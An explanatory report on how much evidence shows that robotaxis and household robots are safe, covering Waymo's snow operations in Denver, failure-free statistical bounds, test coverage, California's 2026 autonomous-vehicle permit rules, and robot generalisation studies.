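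Waymo opened its Denver service to the public on 1 September. CBS News' *Waymo begins offering rides in Denver* reports that the service covers 60 square miles and takes passengers from a sign-up list. In October, Waymo began driverless rides in Detroit for employees only, according to *Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities* (2026).

Waymo had opened a driverless passenger service in Denver, where it snows, but was apparently not yet running it on snowy roads. TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* notes that the company did not say whether its Denver cars would drive in snow. On 23 November 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* described Waymo as still testing in snow and winter conditions. A few passengers may still have ridden through light snow, since Waymo has not announced how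 much snow would make it stop the service. Other companies run robotaxis in places with snowy winters, such as Zagreb, so Waymo's case does not show whether the rest of the industry carries passengers in snow.

### More miles but little more snow

Denver gets about 56 inches of snow a year on average, but the winter of 2025–26 was its hottest and driest in nearly a century, according to Westword's *Will Denver's Snowless Winter Affect Waymo's Rollout?* About a dozen Waymo cars spent five months there and encountered hardly any winter weather.

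Waymo's safety record grew by about 100 million driverless miles in the first half of 2026, all of them in five areas where snow is rare. If readiness were judged only by the amount of data, those miles would count as preparation for a Denver winter, even though they included little driving in snow.

The failure-free calculation from RAND's report gives a sense of how little a large total can reveal about snow. Take a company that has driven 10 million driverless miles without an injury, 20,000 of them on snow. The 95 per cent upper limit on its injury rate is 2.996 divided by the number of miles:

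| Miles without an injury | Upper limit, injuries per million miles |
|---|---|
| 10 million in all conditions | 0.3 |
| 20,000 on snow | 150 |
| 90,000 on snow | 33 |
| 795,000 on snow | 3.8 |

The overall limit of 0.3 is far below the 3.77 injury crashes per million miles that Waymo expects of human drivers in its five areas, but the limit of 150 for snow is about 40 times that human rate. The human rate on snow would be a fairer benchmark and is probably higher, but even if it were ten times higher, 20,000 miles on snow would be too few to show that the cars matched it. Another 10 million miles on dry roads would halve the overall limit to 0.15 but leave the limit for snow unchanged.

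The 150 is based only on what the snow miles prove by themselves, so it is not a forecast. A company with no injuries on snow may have an excellent system, and its engineers also know a good deal about that system from dry roads, such as whether it yields to pedestrians it has detected. The calculation leaves this out. To justify a better figure, the company has to argue that evidence from elsewhere applies to snow.

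### Evidence from other cities

Waymo made that argument when reporters asked about Denver's dry winter. It said that "what one vehicle learns benefits the entire fleet", and gave snowstorms in Minneapolis and record cold in Florida as examples. *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout* (Fish, 2026) includes the full statement.

This is convincing as a claim about training. Every car runs the same software, so a recording of a half-buried stop sign in Detroit can improve the cars in Denver. Tyres grip packed snow much the same way in both cities. Waymo probably learned more from heavy lake-effect snow in the Midwest than it would have from an average Denver winter.

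It is less convincing as a claim that Waymo has tested its cars for Denver. Cold weather in Florida tests batteries and heaters, but little else that matters on a snowy street. Waymo told Hunt that it was learning "how each city responds to snow", including road maintenance and closures, which implies that some of the knowledge is local. Denver's strong sun often melts snow during the day, and the water freezes again overnight. A car trained mainly on packed snow would meet patches of ice between stretches of bare road, and it has reason to drive faster on the bare stretches.

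What Waymo's cars learned in other cities did not fully transfer to Denver, even in good weather. They had passed a great many road-closure signs elsewhere before one car drove past barricades into a Denver farmers' market. City officials, quoted in Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars*, said the car had mistaken a moved road-closure sign for the edge of the road.

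A developer can test whether evidence from some cities applies to another by predicting what will happen there. Waymo could use its miles in Detroit and Minneapolis to estimate how often an operator would have to intervene on snow in Denver, say five times per thousand miles. If its Denver cars drove 2,000 miles on snow that winter, about ten interventions would fit the prediction, and 25 would be a clear sign that Denver was harder. The test would not measure the injury rate, and it depends on operators in all three cities intervening for the same reasons. But it needs far fewer miles than waiting for injuries, and even a dry winter has a few days of snow on which to run it.

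Under the method Zhao and colleagues published in 2020, an assessor who is less sure that a new city is at least as safe as the old one must require more clean miles there. The same applies to a change of weather, and few people would be sure that a car is at least as safe on snow as on dry tarmac.

### What snow changes for the car

"Snow" covers at least seven conditions, and a car may handle some of them well and others badly:

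| Condition | Seeing | Braking and steering | Where to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling snow | Shortens the view and clutters sensor data | | |
| Covered markings and signs | Hides lane edges and parts of signs | | Hides crossings and no-stopping zones |
| Ice | Black ice is nearly invisible | Greatly lengthens stopping distances | A parked car may slide on a slope |
| Slush | Splashes onto sensors | Reduces grip and drags at the wheels | |
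| Snowbanks | Hide kerbs and people | Narrow the road | Block the kerb and the car's doors |
| Blocked sensors | Remove part of the view | | May force the car to stop at once |
| Changed behaviour of other people | Pedestrians appear in unusual places | Other cars may slide | Cars park further from the kerb |

Most of these conditions affect what a car's sensors can detect. Frances Zhu, who studies autonomous systems at the Colorado School of Mines, told Westword that a car has to rely on its map and on surrounding vehicles when snow covers the lane markings. She added that software has difficulty with partly clear streets, where people use curb edges and snowbanks as guides. Koopman told Hawkins that a person still recognises a stop sign when only a third of it is showing, but a machine-learning model may not if its training included no partly hidden signs. He expected cars with radar, lidar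 and cameras to cope better than cars with cameras alone, because radar still works in blowing snow.

Developers can test much of this without putting anyone at risk. They can spray a sensor with slush in a cold chamber, or cover part of each sign in old recordings and check whether the software still detects it. They can also record what the system detects while a person drives. These tests don't show how the car behaves once its tires lose grip.

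Stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. At 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, a car that can slow by 7 m/s² on dry tarmac stops in about 13 metres. On packed snow it may manage only 2 m/s², and on ice 1:

| Surface | Deceleration | Distance to stop from 30 mph | Speed from which it could stop in 13 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry tarmac | 7 m/s² | 13 m | 30 mph |
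| Packed snow | 2 m/s² | 45 m | 16 mph |
| Ice | 1 m/s² | 90 m | 11 mph |

A car that detects a pedestrian clearly at 40 metres can therefore still hit her. It has to slow down before it detects her, so it must estimate how slippery the road is. Waymo says its software distinguishes snow, slush and ice from bare road and lowers the car's speed when it detects less traction. But a car can measure its grip on a slippery patch only once it is on it. Chen told Hawkins that a Waymo that encounters such a patch reports the location to the rest of the fleet. This helps the cars that follow if the ice hasn't melted or spread since. Chen also said the system could handle black ice and cited freezing weather in Austin the winter before. Zhu calls black ice "nearly invisible even to advanced sensors". Both could be right if the car handles ice mostly by responding well once it starts to slip, which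 would be much safer at 15 mph than at 40.

Hunt reports that Waymo's cars could already steer around snowbanks but that the company was still working on where to let passengers in and out. For the time being, passengers could press a button in the app to make the car pull further ahead. An empty car that needs to get out of traffic has no passenger to press the button, and a snowbank may block the space it would pull into.

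The hardest part of snow to reproduce on a test track is how other people behave in it. Pedestrians walk in the road when nobody has cleared the pavement, and drivers follow the tyre tracks of earlier cars even where the tracks straddle two lanes. A robotaxi that keeps strictly to the lanes on its map could surprise the people around it.

### Describing an operational design domain

ISO 34503, an international standard published in 2023, gives developers and regulators a shared vocabulary for describing an operational design domain (ODD). The vocabulary has three main branches: scenery, such as roads and junctions; environmental conditions, such as weather and light; and dynamic elements, meaning other road users and the vehicle itself. The standard classifies falling snow as weather and snow lying on the road as a road surface condition.

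A road can stay icy for days after snow stops falling. If a company's rule mentions only snowfall, its cars may return to the streets while the ice is still there.

An ODD can also either list what is allowed and exclude everything else, or list what is excluded and allow everything else. If the engineers forget about freezing rain, the first form keeps the cars off the road and the second lets them drive in it. The first is safer for a new service, though it may stop the cars for harmless conditions that nobody thought to list.

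In either form, the ODD defines only where the system is meant to work. To judge whether it works there, a tester needs to measure how many of the listed conditions the tests have included.

### Testing every pair of conditions

A simple measure of coverage is the share of individual conditions that appear in at least one test. Say a tester picks ten factors with three values each. Snowfall might be none, light or heavy; the road surface bare, snowy or icy; and the lane markings visible, partly covered or buried. Three tests could include all 30 values. One of them could combine heavy snow, ice and buried markings, and if the car failed it, the tester wouldn't know which condition caused the failure. If the car passed, heavy snow on a bare road would still be untested.

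Testing every combination of ten factors with three values each would take 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, tests. Pairwise testing covers every pair of values instead, a compromise from ordinary software engineering, where many failures depend on only one or two settings. The ten factors form 45 pairs, each with nine combinations of values, which makes 405 value pairs. Each test covers 45 of them, so a well-chosen set of about 15 tests can cover them all.

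| What the tests include | Number to cover | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every value | 30 | 3 |
| Every pair of values | 405 | about 15 |
| Every set of three values | 3,240 | at least 27 |
| Every full combination | 59,049 | 59,049 |

Pairwise testing needs far fewer tests than trying every combination, and it would catch a car that always fails when heavy snow coincides with darkness. It can easily miss a fault that appears only when three conditions occur together. For example, a car might stop in time behind a stationary vehicle on level ice or on a bare slope, yet slide into one on an icy slope. Each of the 15 tests contains 120 sets of three values, so together they include at most 1,800 of the 3,240 possible sets. At least 44 per cent remain untested, even though the developer can truthfully claim to have covered every pair.

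One pass is also weak evidence when the result depends partly on chance, because a car that slides into the vehicle ahead in a tenth of attempts still has a 90 per cent chance of passing a single test. To be 95 per cent confident that the car fails a given test less than 1 per cent of the time, the tester needs 299 passes in a row, or about 4,500 runs for all 15 tests. That many runs would be laborious on a frozen test track. They are easy to do in simulation, but the results are useful only if the simulated ice behaves like real ice.

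Coverage also depends on which values testers choose for each factor. "Snowy" might mean a dry dusting at −15°C or wet slush at freezing point, and a tester who tries one has nominally covered both. Testers also miss any factor that nobody listed, such as salt drying on a camera.

The 405 pairs also don't all matter equally. Heavy snow at night is common in a Denver January, while some other pairs hardly ever occur. Weighting each condition by the miles the service will drive in it corrects this, as the Michigan researchers did with their dangerous events, but a high overall figure can then hide a gap. If 3 per cent of a year's miles in Denver would be on snow, a developer that had tested everything except snow could claim 97 per cent coverage, even though its coverage during a snowstorm would be close to zero. A company should therefore publish coverage for snow separately, along with the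 number of miles it is based on.

### Withdrawing the cars before a storm

The alternative is to leave snow out of the ODD and take the cars off the road when it arrives. TNW reports that Waymo designs its cars to stop safely when conditions deteriorate, which the company compares to a motorcyclist sheltering under an overpass. Chen said Waymo might pause its service if the roads became unsafe and most people stayed home, and that the threshold would differ between cities.

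A robotaxi company can reasonably exclude snow from its service, but it has commercial reasons not to. Chen told Hawkins that Waymo wanted a service people could use for more than "eight or nine or ten months out of the year". Suspending service in snow can also make passengers less safe if they turn to human drivers who are worse on snow than the robotaxis would have been, though nobody can show that human drivers are worse without a record of driverless operation on snow.

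To withdraw its cars before snow arrives, a company needs a forecast for the streets it serves, current measurements of the road surface, and enough warning to clear the fleet. If 600 cars are out and depots can take 200 an hour, clearing them takes three hours. The company also has to decide how likely a storm must be before it acts. If it waits until snow is more likely than not, it will leave cars out whenever the forecast chance is 40 per cent, and snow will arrive on four in ten of those occasions.

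Waymo's experience with rain suggests how hard this is. It paused its Bay Area service on Christmas Day 2025 after an official flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. Waymo explained in Quartz (2026) that roads in Atlanta began to flood the following May, soon after the company's flood recall, before the National Weather Service had issued any warning. An empty Waymo car entered the water and stayed there for about an hour.

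Waymo followed the Bay Area storm of Wednesday 18 November 2026 for hours beforehand and reduced the number of cars on the road, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). It suspended the service only after 11 a.m., when some streets were already under water. San Francisco's mayor counted at least five stranded Waymos. One passenger sat at a flooded junction for half an hour until staff remotely moved her car into the right-hand lane. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded* (2026) reports that Waymo told customers in its app that the service would resume "when road conditions improve and the forecast looks clear".

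Waymo acted earlier the next time. After several days of talks with the mayor about further storms, it announced a pause on Sunday 22 November and stopped the service at 4 a.m. on Monday. This is the better procedure because the company could take its cars off the streets while they were still within their ODD, although it loses some business whenever a storm turns out to be mild.

Suspending service in the app only stops new bookings, so the operator still has to deal with the cars already on the road. During a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, Waymo directed its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to its depots in waves, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Snow would make both steps harder, because a car parked at the kerb may block a snowplough or be buried by one, and the roads may get worse before a waiting car can return to the depot.

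So even a company that excludes snow needs cars that can drive in it for a few miles. Much weaker evidence is enough for this, because the cars would drive so little on snow. Waymo had 60 vehicles in Denver in November, by the city's count. If unexpected snow caught all 60 on the road ten times in a winter and each drove three miles to safety, they would cover 1,800 miles on snow. Even at the upper limit of 150 injuries per million miles, that would cause 0.27 injuries on average. If the same cars instead worked normally through 30 snowy days, at 100 miles a day each, they would cover 180,000 miles, and at the same rate they would cause 27 injuries. A record of 20,000 clean miles may therefore be enough to justify a trip back to the depot, but it is far from enough to justify a winter service.

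The company could expand that service in stages, starting on ploughed streets in light snow and putting operators back on board for anything worse. If 60 cars together drove 180,000 miles a winter, they would need about four and a half winters without an injury to show that they match the human benchmark of 3.77 per million miles. A fleet of 600 would need less than one winter.

In Denver, Waymo makes these decisions alone. Colorado law bars the city from regulating driverless cars, and Waymo met the state's safety requirement by ticking a box to certify that its technology was safe, according to officials quoted by Denver7. In the EU, according to TNW, authorities must approve the ODD, including its weather limits, and the car must bring itself to a minimal risk condition when it reaches those limits. Waymo plans to open in Munich in late 2027, as winter begins.

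## California's permit rules: minimum test miles and operating limits

California requires much more than Colorado's checkbox before a company may remove its safety operators. The state's DMV announced its current rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A developer must drive a minimum number of test miles throughout its operational design domain (ODD), describe its safety case, and satisfy the department that its vehicles do not pose an unreasonable risk. The rules therefore set a minimum amount of driving data, but only loosely require that it cover the ODD.

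### Three permits

A developer needs a permit to test with a safety operator, then one for driverless testing, and then one for deployment, which allows it to serve the public. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for Article 3.7 of the state's regulations covers both kinds of testing, and the DMV's *Order to Adopt* for Article 3.8 covers deployment.

| Permit sought | Light vehicles | Heavy trucks |
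|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety operator | No minimum | No minimum |
| Driverless testing | 50,000 miles with an operator | 500,000 miles with an operator, at least 100,000 of them in California |
| Driverless deployment | Another 50,000 under the driverless testing permit | Another 500,000 under the driverless testing permit, at least 100,000 of them in California |
| Major change to a driverless permit | 25,000 miles | 250,000 miles, at least 50,000 of them in California |

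Vehicles that cannot exceed 25 mph need only 10,000 test miles at each step. The main minimums match those in the draft that Carrier Management (2025) reported a year earlier, so three rounds of public comment did not change them.

Before getting its first permit, the developer must test its vehicles in controlled conditions that resemble each ODD as closely as practicable. It also needs $5 million of insurance and operators with good driving records and special training. During testing, it may carry members of the public but not charge them. A robotaxi company with a deployment permit must also meet the California Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements before it can sell rides (Inside Global Tech, 2026).

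Only miles that the system drives itself on public roads count toward the minimum. For light vehicles, those miles must be driven under a California permit, so Waymo's long record in Phoenix would not have counted. A truck developer may drive up to 400,000 of each 500,000 miles in other states if conditions there match or are comparable to those in its intended California ODD. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that comparable conditions share features such as road type, speed, climate, signs and markings. The department will judge the evidence that conditions are comparable, so truck developers face the same problem of transferring evidence that Waymo faced with snow in Denver.

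The driverless testing permit depends on whether anyone is in the driver's seat, so a mile with an employee in the passenger seat or a crew in a following car appears to count towards deployment. A company could therefore meet the second minimum without driving any of those miles unsupervised.

### Changes that need new approval

A company with a driverless permit must apply again if it wants to use a new type of road or area, raise its top speed by more than 15 mph, change its hours, add a vehicle model or lift a restriction such as a ban on driving in rain. CBS News reported that Waymo's permitted area grew in November 2025 from the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and most of Los Angeles to the entire Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California. Under the new rules, that expansion would have required another application, and 25,000 test miles spread over the new area would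 have met the minimum.

An ordinary software update is not on the list of changes that need new approval. The update that made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses did not change where or when they drove, so it would not have needed new approval. The rules also let a company add up its miles across any number of software versions, although RAND's calculation assumes that the system stays the same throughout.

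### What 50,000 miles can show

If a vehicle drives 50,000 miles without an injury, the failure-free calculation gives a 95 per cent upper limit of 60 injuries per million miles, which is 78 times the rate of 0.77 that RAND used for human drivers. For a truck that drives 500,000 miles without an injury, the limit is 6 per million. Both distances are far short of the 275 million miles without a death that RAND's calculation requires.

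It is also easy to drive 50,000 miles without an injury crash. At the human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles that Waymo uses for its five areas, an average driver would have an 83 per cent chance of doing so. A system with ten times that crash rate would have a 15 per cent chance if it drove alone, but a 98 per cent chance with an operator who prevented 99 per cent of its injury crashes.

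The company must report its crashes and other failures, but the rules set no fixed number that disqualifies it. The department decides whether the results are good enough.

The 50,000-mile minimum is more useful for measuring frequent problems. If an operator has to take over because of a system failure once every 1,000 miles, there would be about 50 takeovers in 50,000 miles, enough to put the true rate between roughly 0.7 and 1.3 per 1,000 miles. A regulator could distinguish this system from one that failed every 10,000 miles, and could reasonably refuse to let it drive alone.

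The chance of never meeting a situation during the test depends on how rare it is:

| How often the situation arises | Never met in 50,000 miles | Never met in 500,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 miles | 0.7 per cent | Almost zero |
| Once in 100,000 miles | 61 per cent | 0.7 per cent |
| Once in a million miles | 95 per cent | 61 per cent |
| Once in 10 million miles | 99.5 per cent | 95 per cent |

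The 50,000 miles therefore cover common situations but miss most rare ones. The truck minimum reaches situations about ten times as rare, but a developer is still likely to miss any given situation that occurs less than once in a million miles.

The requirement to drive "throughout the operational design domain" prevents a company from testing on one easy road and then serving a whole city. But the rules do not say how to divide the miles. A company could drive 49,000 miles in dry weather and 1,000 in rain and still claim to have covered both. Even if it spread 50,000 miles evenly over ten districts, by day and night and in dry and wet weather, each of the 40 combinations would get only 1,250 miles. Driving those miles without a failure would show only that the system fails less than once every 417 miles in each combination.

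A large company can meet the 50,000-mile minimum much faster than a small one. Ten cars that each drive 100 miles a day would take 50 days, while Waymo's national fleet covers that distance in a little over two hours. For a large company, the minimum is a formality, and the decision depends on the rest of the application.

### The safety case and the reports

At all three stages, developers must describe a safety case showing that the system does not pose an "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The description must cover hardware and software faults, hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, machine learning risks, cybersecurity, and how the company runs its service. For driverless vehicles, developers must also state the average and maximum delay in the link to remote staff and explain how they tested that their operations can handle those delays.

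The department does not prescribe a standard such as UL 4600 because it believes no single overarching standard exists. It accepts a description of the evidence instead of the evidence itself, which may be highly technical and voluminous. It can consult outside experts, who must keep trade secrets confidential. California therefore has a reviewer who does not work for the company, which Waymo's internal process lacks. How much that reviewer can find depends on what the department asks to see, since a weak test may not be apparent from a well-written description.

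An early version of the rules would have required companies to submit an updated safety case within ten business days of any material change. The department dropped the requirement after commenters said that "material" was unclear and that constant updates would be burdensome. Companies now submit the safety case when they file an application or when the department requests a copy.

Developers also persuaded the California DMV to stop collecting reports of every disengagement, which is each time the automated system is switched off. The DMV agreed that these reports gave no meaningful insight into safety because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. This criticism is sound, because a cautious operator makes a system look worse, as with the hypothetical systems A and B. Companies must instead report takeovers in response to a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably,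 even if a simulation predicts that nothing would have happened.

But the company has to decide what counts as a malfunction. In Tempe, Uber's software kept reclassifying the pedestrian and then delayed braking, as designed. If an operator had taken over in time, Uber might have argued that no component had malfunctioned. The definition also includes "degraded or inhibited" performance, so the department could disagree, but only if it learned of the event.

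Two other reports depend less on the company's judgement. One lists every case of hard braking, defined as a deceleration above 5 m/s² that lasts at least half a second and slows the vehicle by at least 3 m/s. The company must say what object the system was braking for, or that it recognised none, so the report would reveal cars that brake for shadows. However, it covers only roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more, and robotaxis do much of their driving on slower streets. The other report lists vehicles that stop in a traffic lane and need a person to drive or retrieve them. It excludes cars that block a lane but get moving again with a remote operator's advice.

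The department requires permits for remote staff who drive, but not for those who only advise. It reasoned that advisers do not control the vehicle and that individual permits would be a burden in a job with high turnover. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that advisers must still hold a driving licence, and the rules require training for each type of request they handle. The distinction makes sense insofar as advisers do not steer or brake, but their wrong answers can also be dangerous. In Austin, a Waymo passed a school bus after an adviser gave it a wrong answer.

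### The dispute over driverless trucks

Until 2026, California banned autonomous vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds or more from its roads, even for testing, so developers went to Texas. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, for the second time, a bill that would have required a human operator in heavy autonomous vehicles, according to Trucking Dive. The Teamsters union, which represents many truck drivers, had campaigned for the bill.

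Such a bill would have required a human operator no matter how good the evidence became. The DMV's rules let companies remove the operator in stages, but they require ten times as many test miles for trucks as for cars. They also bar driverless trucks from local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, except on direct routes to places such as depots and fuel stations. The department cited the complexity of residential streets, school zones and city centres. It dropped a plan to make companies submit every route, which they had called unworkable as their fleets grew.

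Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that the truck developer Kodiak welcomed the rules for providing clarity while maintaining oversight. Others want stricter treatment of the industry. Robert Sumwalt, a former NTSB chair, told CBS News in 2025 that self-driving vehicles should meet a higher standard than human drivers. In Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026), Todd Spencer, who heads an association of independent truckers, said the industry "fights tooth and nail against even minimal transparency and accountability". He was criticizing a federal exemption on warning lights for stopped trucks, not California's rules. His complaint has some support in California, which dropped or narrowed some reporting requirements at the industry's request, although the department can still demand details of any incident.

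### Restricting a permit instead of suspending it

The DMV's earlier testing rules, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, allowed the department to suspend or revoke a permit. In August 2023, after a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire engine in San Francisco, the department asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the department investigated, and Cruise agreed.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with operators at the wheel.

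The 2026 rules allow the department to impose narrower limits. It can reduce the number of vehicles in an area, exclude certain places, road types or weather conditions, shorten operating hours, or require a safety operator on board. The list is not exhaustive, so the department could also set a speed limit. If the vehicles pose an "imminent hazard", the restriction can take effect immediately, and requesting a hearing does not delay it.

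The department used this power in November 2026, when it barred Waymo from freeways but not from other streets. Waymo replied that there had been no injuries or collisions, but the legal test for an imminent hazard requires only "a substantial likelihood" that a severe injury may occur before an investigation is complete.

The department could apparently have gone further, because the rules allow it to immediately suspend any deployed vehicles under an open federal recall of their automated driving system. Waymo's two recalls that month covered its whole driverless fleet, so such a suspension could also have taken its cars off city streets, where their injury record was good.

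A narrower power would have been less useful against Cruise. The dangerous pull-over could have followed a collision on any street at any hour, so closing some roads would not have removed the risk. Requiring an operator in every car would have removed it, but the suspension already had that effect. Limits on roads or weather also would not have resolved the department's loss of trust in Cruise's reporting. Restrictions work best when the fault occurs in an identifiable part of the ODD and the regulator believes the company's account of it.

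To have a restriction lifted, a company must submit data on how it has corrected the problem and satisfy the department. The rules set no minimum mileage for this. That is sensible for construction zones, because 25,000 miles on open freeway might include very few of them. A hundred staged lane closures would be better evidence.

Emergency officials can also impose temporary limits. Since July 2026, a company has had two minutes after an official's message to direct its light driverless vehicles to leave or avoid an area. This could keep cars away from a fire or a flooded street if someone has noticed the danger and sent the message.

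### Legal tests elsewhere

The European Union's regulation on fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, gives an indicative limit of 10<sup>−7</sup> deaths per hour of operation for bringing such vehicles to market. California has no equivalent figure. By the failure-free formula, showing with 95 per cent confidence that vehicles meet this limit would take 2.996 / 10<sup>−7</sup>, or about 30 million, hours without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night would need 34 years to complete those hours.

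At 25 mph, 30 million hours is 750 million miles, and the European limit equals 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, well under half the American rate that RAND used. At 60 mph the limit is less than 0.2, because a faster vehicle covers more miles in each hour, so it is stricter per mile on motorways than in cities. Waymo's 271 million miles would amount to about 11 million hours at an assumed 25 mph. The European limit is only indicative, and a manufacturer may use other measures if it can show that they lead to an absence of unreasonable risk. It can support its claim with simulation and track tests.

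United Nations Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, defines its test by driving situation. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. For some cut-ins, the regulation specifies this with a formula. The system must avoid a collision if, when the other car enters the lane, the time left before impact exceeds the difference in speed divided by 12 m/s², plus 0.35 seconds. If the other car is 10 metres per second slower, the threshold is about 1.2 seconds. A tester can check this in an afternoon, but only for the situations that the regulation describes.

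Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles under which authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, but there is no crash rate for careful and competent drivers to compare the vehicles with. Regulators will probably have to rely on scenario tests and models of a good driver, as Waymo does for collision avoidance.

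Texas sets no minimum mileage. Under a 2017 law, a company could run driverless vehicles without a special state permit if the vehicles could obey traffic laws, recorded data, and were registered and insured. A 2025 law added a state authorisation for commercial services, which rests largely on the company's own certification and which the state can restrict or withdraw. Texas relies mainly on acting after something goes wrong. A truck developer can remove its operators in Texas first and, if the roads are comparable, use up to 400,000 of the driverless miles it logs there in its application to deploy in California.

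## Experiments with robots in unfamiliar homes

A robotaxi company can map a city before it opens there, but a household robot starts work among furniture, bedding and crockery that its engineers have never seen. For every home it sells to, the robot's maker has to argue that evidence from elsewhere applies, just as a truck developer does when it uses miles driven in Texas to support its case in California. Researchers have therefore begun to test robots in homes that they left out of the training data.

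### The π0.5 robot and its chores

In April 2025, the American robotics company Physical Intelligence published a detailed test of this kind in *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025). The company trained a model that turns camera images and an instruction in everyday language into movements. The model controlled wheeled robots with four cameras, a torso that moves up and down, and two arms with grippers. When told to clean a bedroom, it first generates a short step in words, such as "pick up the pillow", and then the movements for that step. The control system adds no collision detection, so it lacks the simple, separate safeguard that Zhao and colleagues suggested for cars.

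The researchers recorded about 400 hours of these robots doing chores in about 100 homes. Those recordings supplied only 2.4 per cent of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from sources including fixed robot arms in other homes, various robots in laboratories, and captioned pictures from the web. In a second phase, the researchers added sessions in which people coached a robot through a chore step by step.

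They then scored the robots on four chores:

| Chore | Points available | A failed attempt that still scores well |
|---|---|---|
| Put four dishes in the sink | 8: one for picking up each dish, one for placing it | One dish dropped on the way: 88 per cent |
| Put an item in a drawer | 4: pick up, open, put in, close | Drawer left open: 75 per cent |
| Put clothing in a laundry basket | 3: pick up, place in or on the basket, get it fully inside | Sleeve hanging out: 67 per cent |
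| Make a bed | 5: cover the sheets, place two pillows, and do both neatly | One pillow left on the floor: 60 per cent |

The score therefore measures progress through a chore, and a robot could average 80 per cent while seldom finishing one. Black and colleagues also removed trials that ended early because of robot failures, time limits or other causes. Excluding them is reasonable when comparing two models, but a customer would count a breakdown halfway through the dishes as a failure.

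The researchers tested the first three chores in three real homes, ten times in each room, and found that the robots consistently succeeded. They compared models in mock kitchens and bedrooms, where they could repeat the same set-up. The training data included all four chores, so only the rooms and objects were new to the robot.

### Adding training homes

The researchers tested the effect of variety by training versions of the model on mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Each version was trained on the same number of distinct samples, so versions with more locations had fewer samples from each. The average score in the mock rooms generally rose with the number of locations.

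The 104-location version scored about as well as a version trained on data from the test rooms themselves. This suggests that most of the robot's remaining mistakes were ones it would also have made in a room it knew. With only about 40 trials per version, though, the study could easily have missed a gap of ten points.

The number of homes was not enough by itself. Versions that learned only from the mobile robots, without the other sources, did much worse, even with data from the test rooms. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) gives figures for a test in which the robot had to put unfamiliar kinds of object, such as a funnel, into a drawer:

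| Training data | Success with unfamiliar kinds of object |
|---|---|
| Everything | 94 per cent |
| Without web data | 74 per cent |
| Without laboratory robots | 49 per cent |
| Without fixed arms in other homes | 31 per cent |

A data-count criterion based on the robot's own hours would miss most of this. The 400 hours were the same in every row.

In another comparison, the robot scored lower when a human expert chose each step and described it in words than when the model chose the steps. Better instructions would therefore not have prevented most of the remaining mistakes. Some were physical, such as failing to open a drawer with an unfamiliar handle, and Black and colleagues call these challenges "persistent" in certain environments. A robot with an average success rate of 90 per cent might fail one time in ten in every home, or every time in one home out of ten.

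### More demonstrations or more homes

An earlier study, *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024), had separated variety from quantity more thoroughly. The researchers recorded over 40,000 demonstrations by people using a hand-held gripper and ran more than 15,000 robot trials. They began with two tasks, in which the robot either picked up a capped bottle, tilted it over a mug and set it on a coaster, or placed a computer mouse on a mouse pad.

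The researchers varied the number of environments, objects and demonstrations separately, and tested each trained model on environments or objects it had not met. They scored each step out of three and scaled the total so that a perfect run scored 1. The shortfall from a perfect score followed a power law:

*Y* = β*X*<sup>α</sup>

Here *Y* is 1 minus the score, and *X* is the number of training environments, of objects, or of environments each paired with a different object. The exponent α is negative, so *Y* shrinks as *X* grows. Performance did not follow this law when demonstrations were added in the same places. With 8, 16 and 32 pairs, it stopped improving at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or about 50 per pair.

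A simple model from statistics shows why. Suppose the right movement varies from home to home with variance *a*, and from one demonstration to the next in the same home with variance *b*. If an engineer estimates the typical movement from *H* homes with *K* demonstrations each, the variance of the estimate is:

*a*/*H* + *b*/(*HK*)

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 10, eight homes with 50 demonstrations each give 0.15. Collecting ten times as many demonstrations in the same homes lowers this only to 0.13, because the first term does not change. Collecting 50 demonstrations in each of 80 homes lowers it to 0.015. A neural network does more than calculate an average, but it has a similar problem. If every demonstration is from one kitchen, the model may learn to reach towards the window instead of the mug, and a thousand more demonstrations there will not correct this.

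Lin and colleagues then applied their recipe of 32 pairs with 50 demonstrations per pair to two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data in an afternoon. In eight unseen environments, the robot succeeded in 87.5 per cent of attempts to fold towels and 90 per cent of attempts to unplug chargers.

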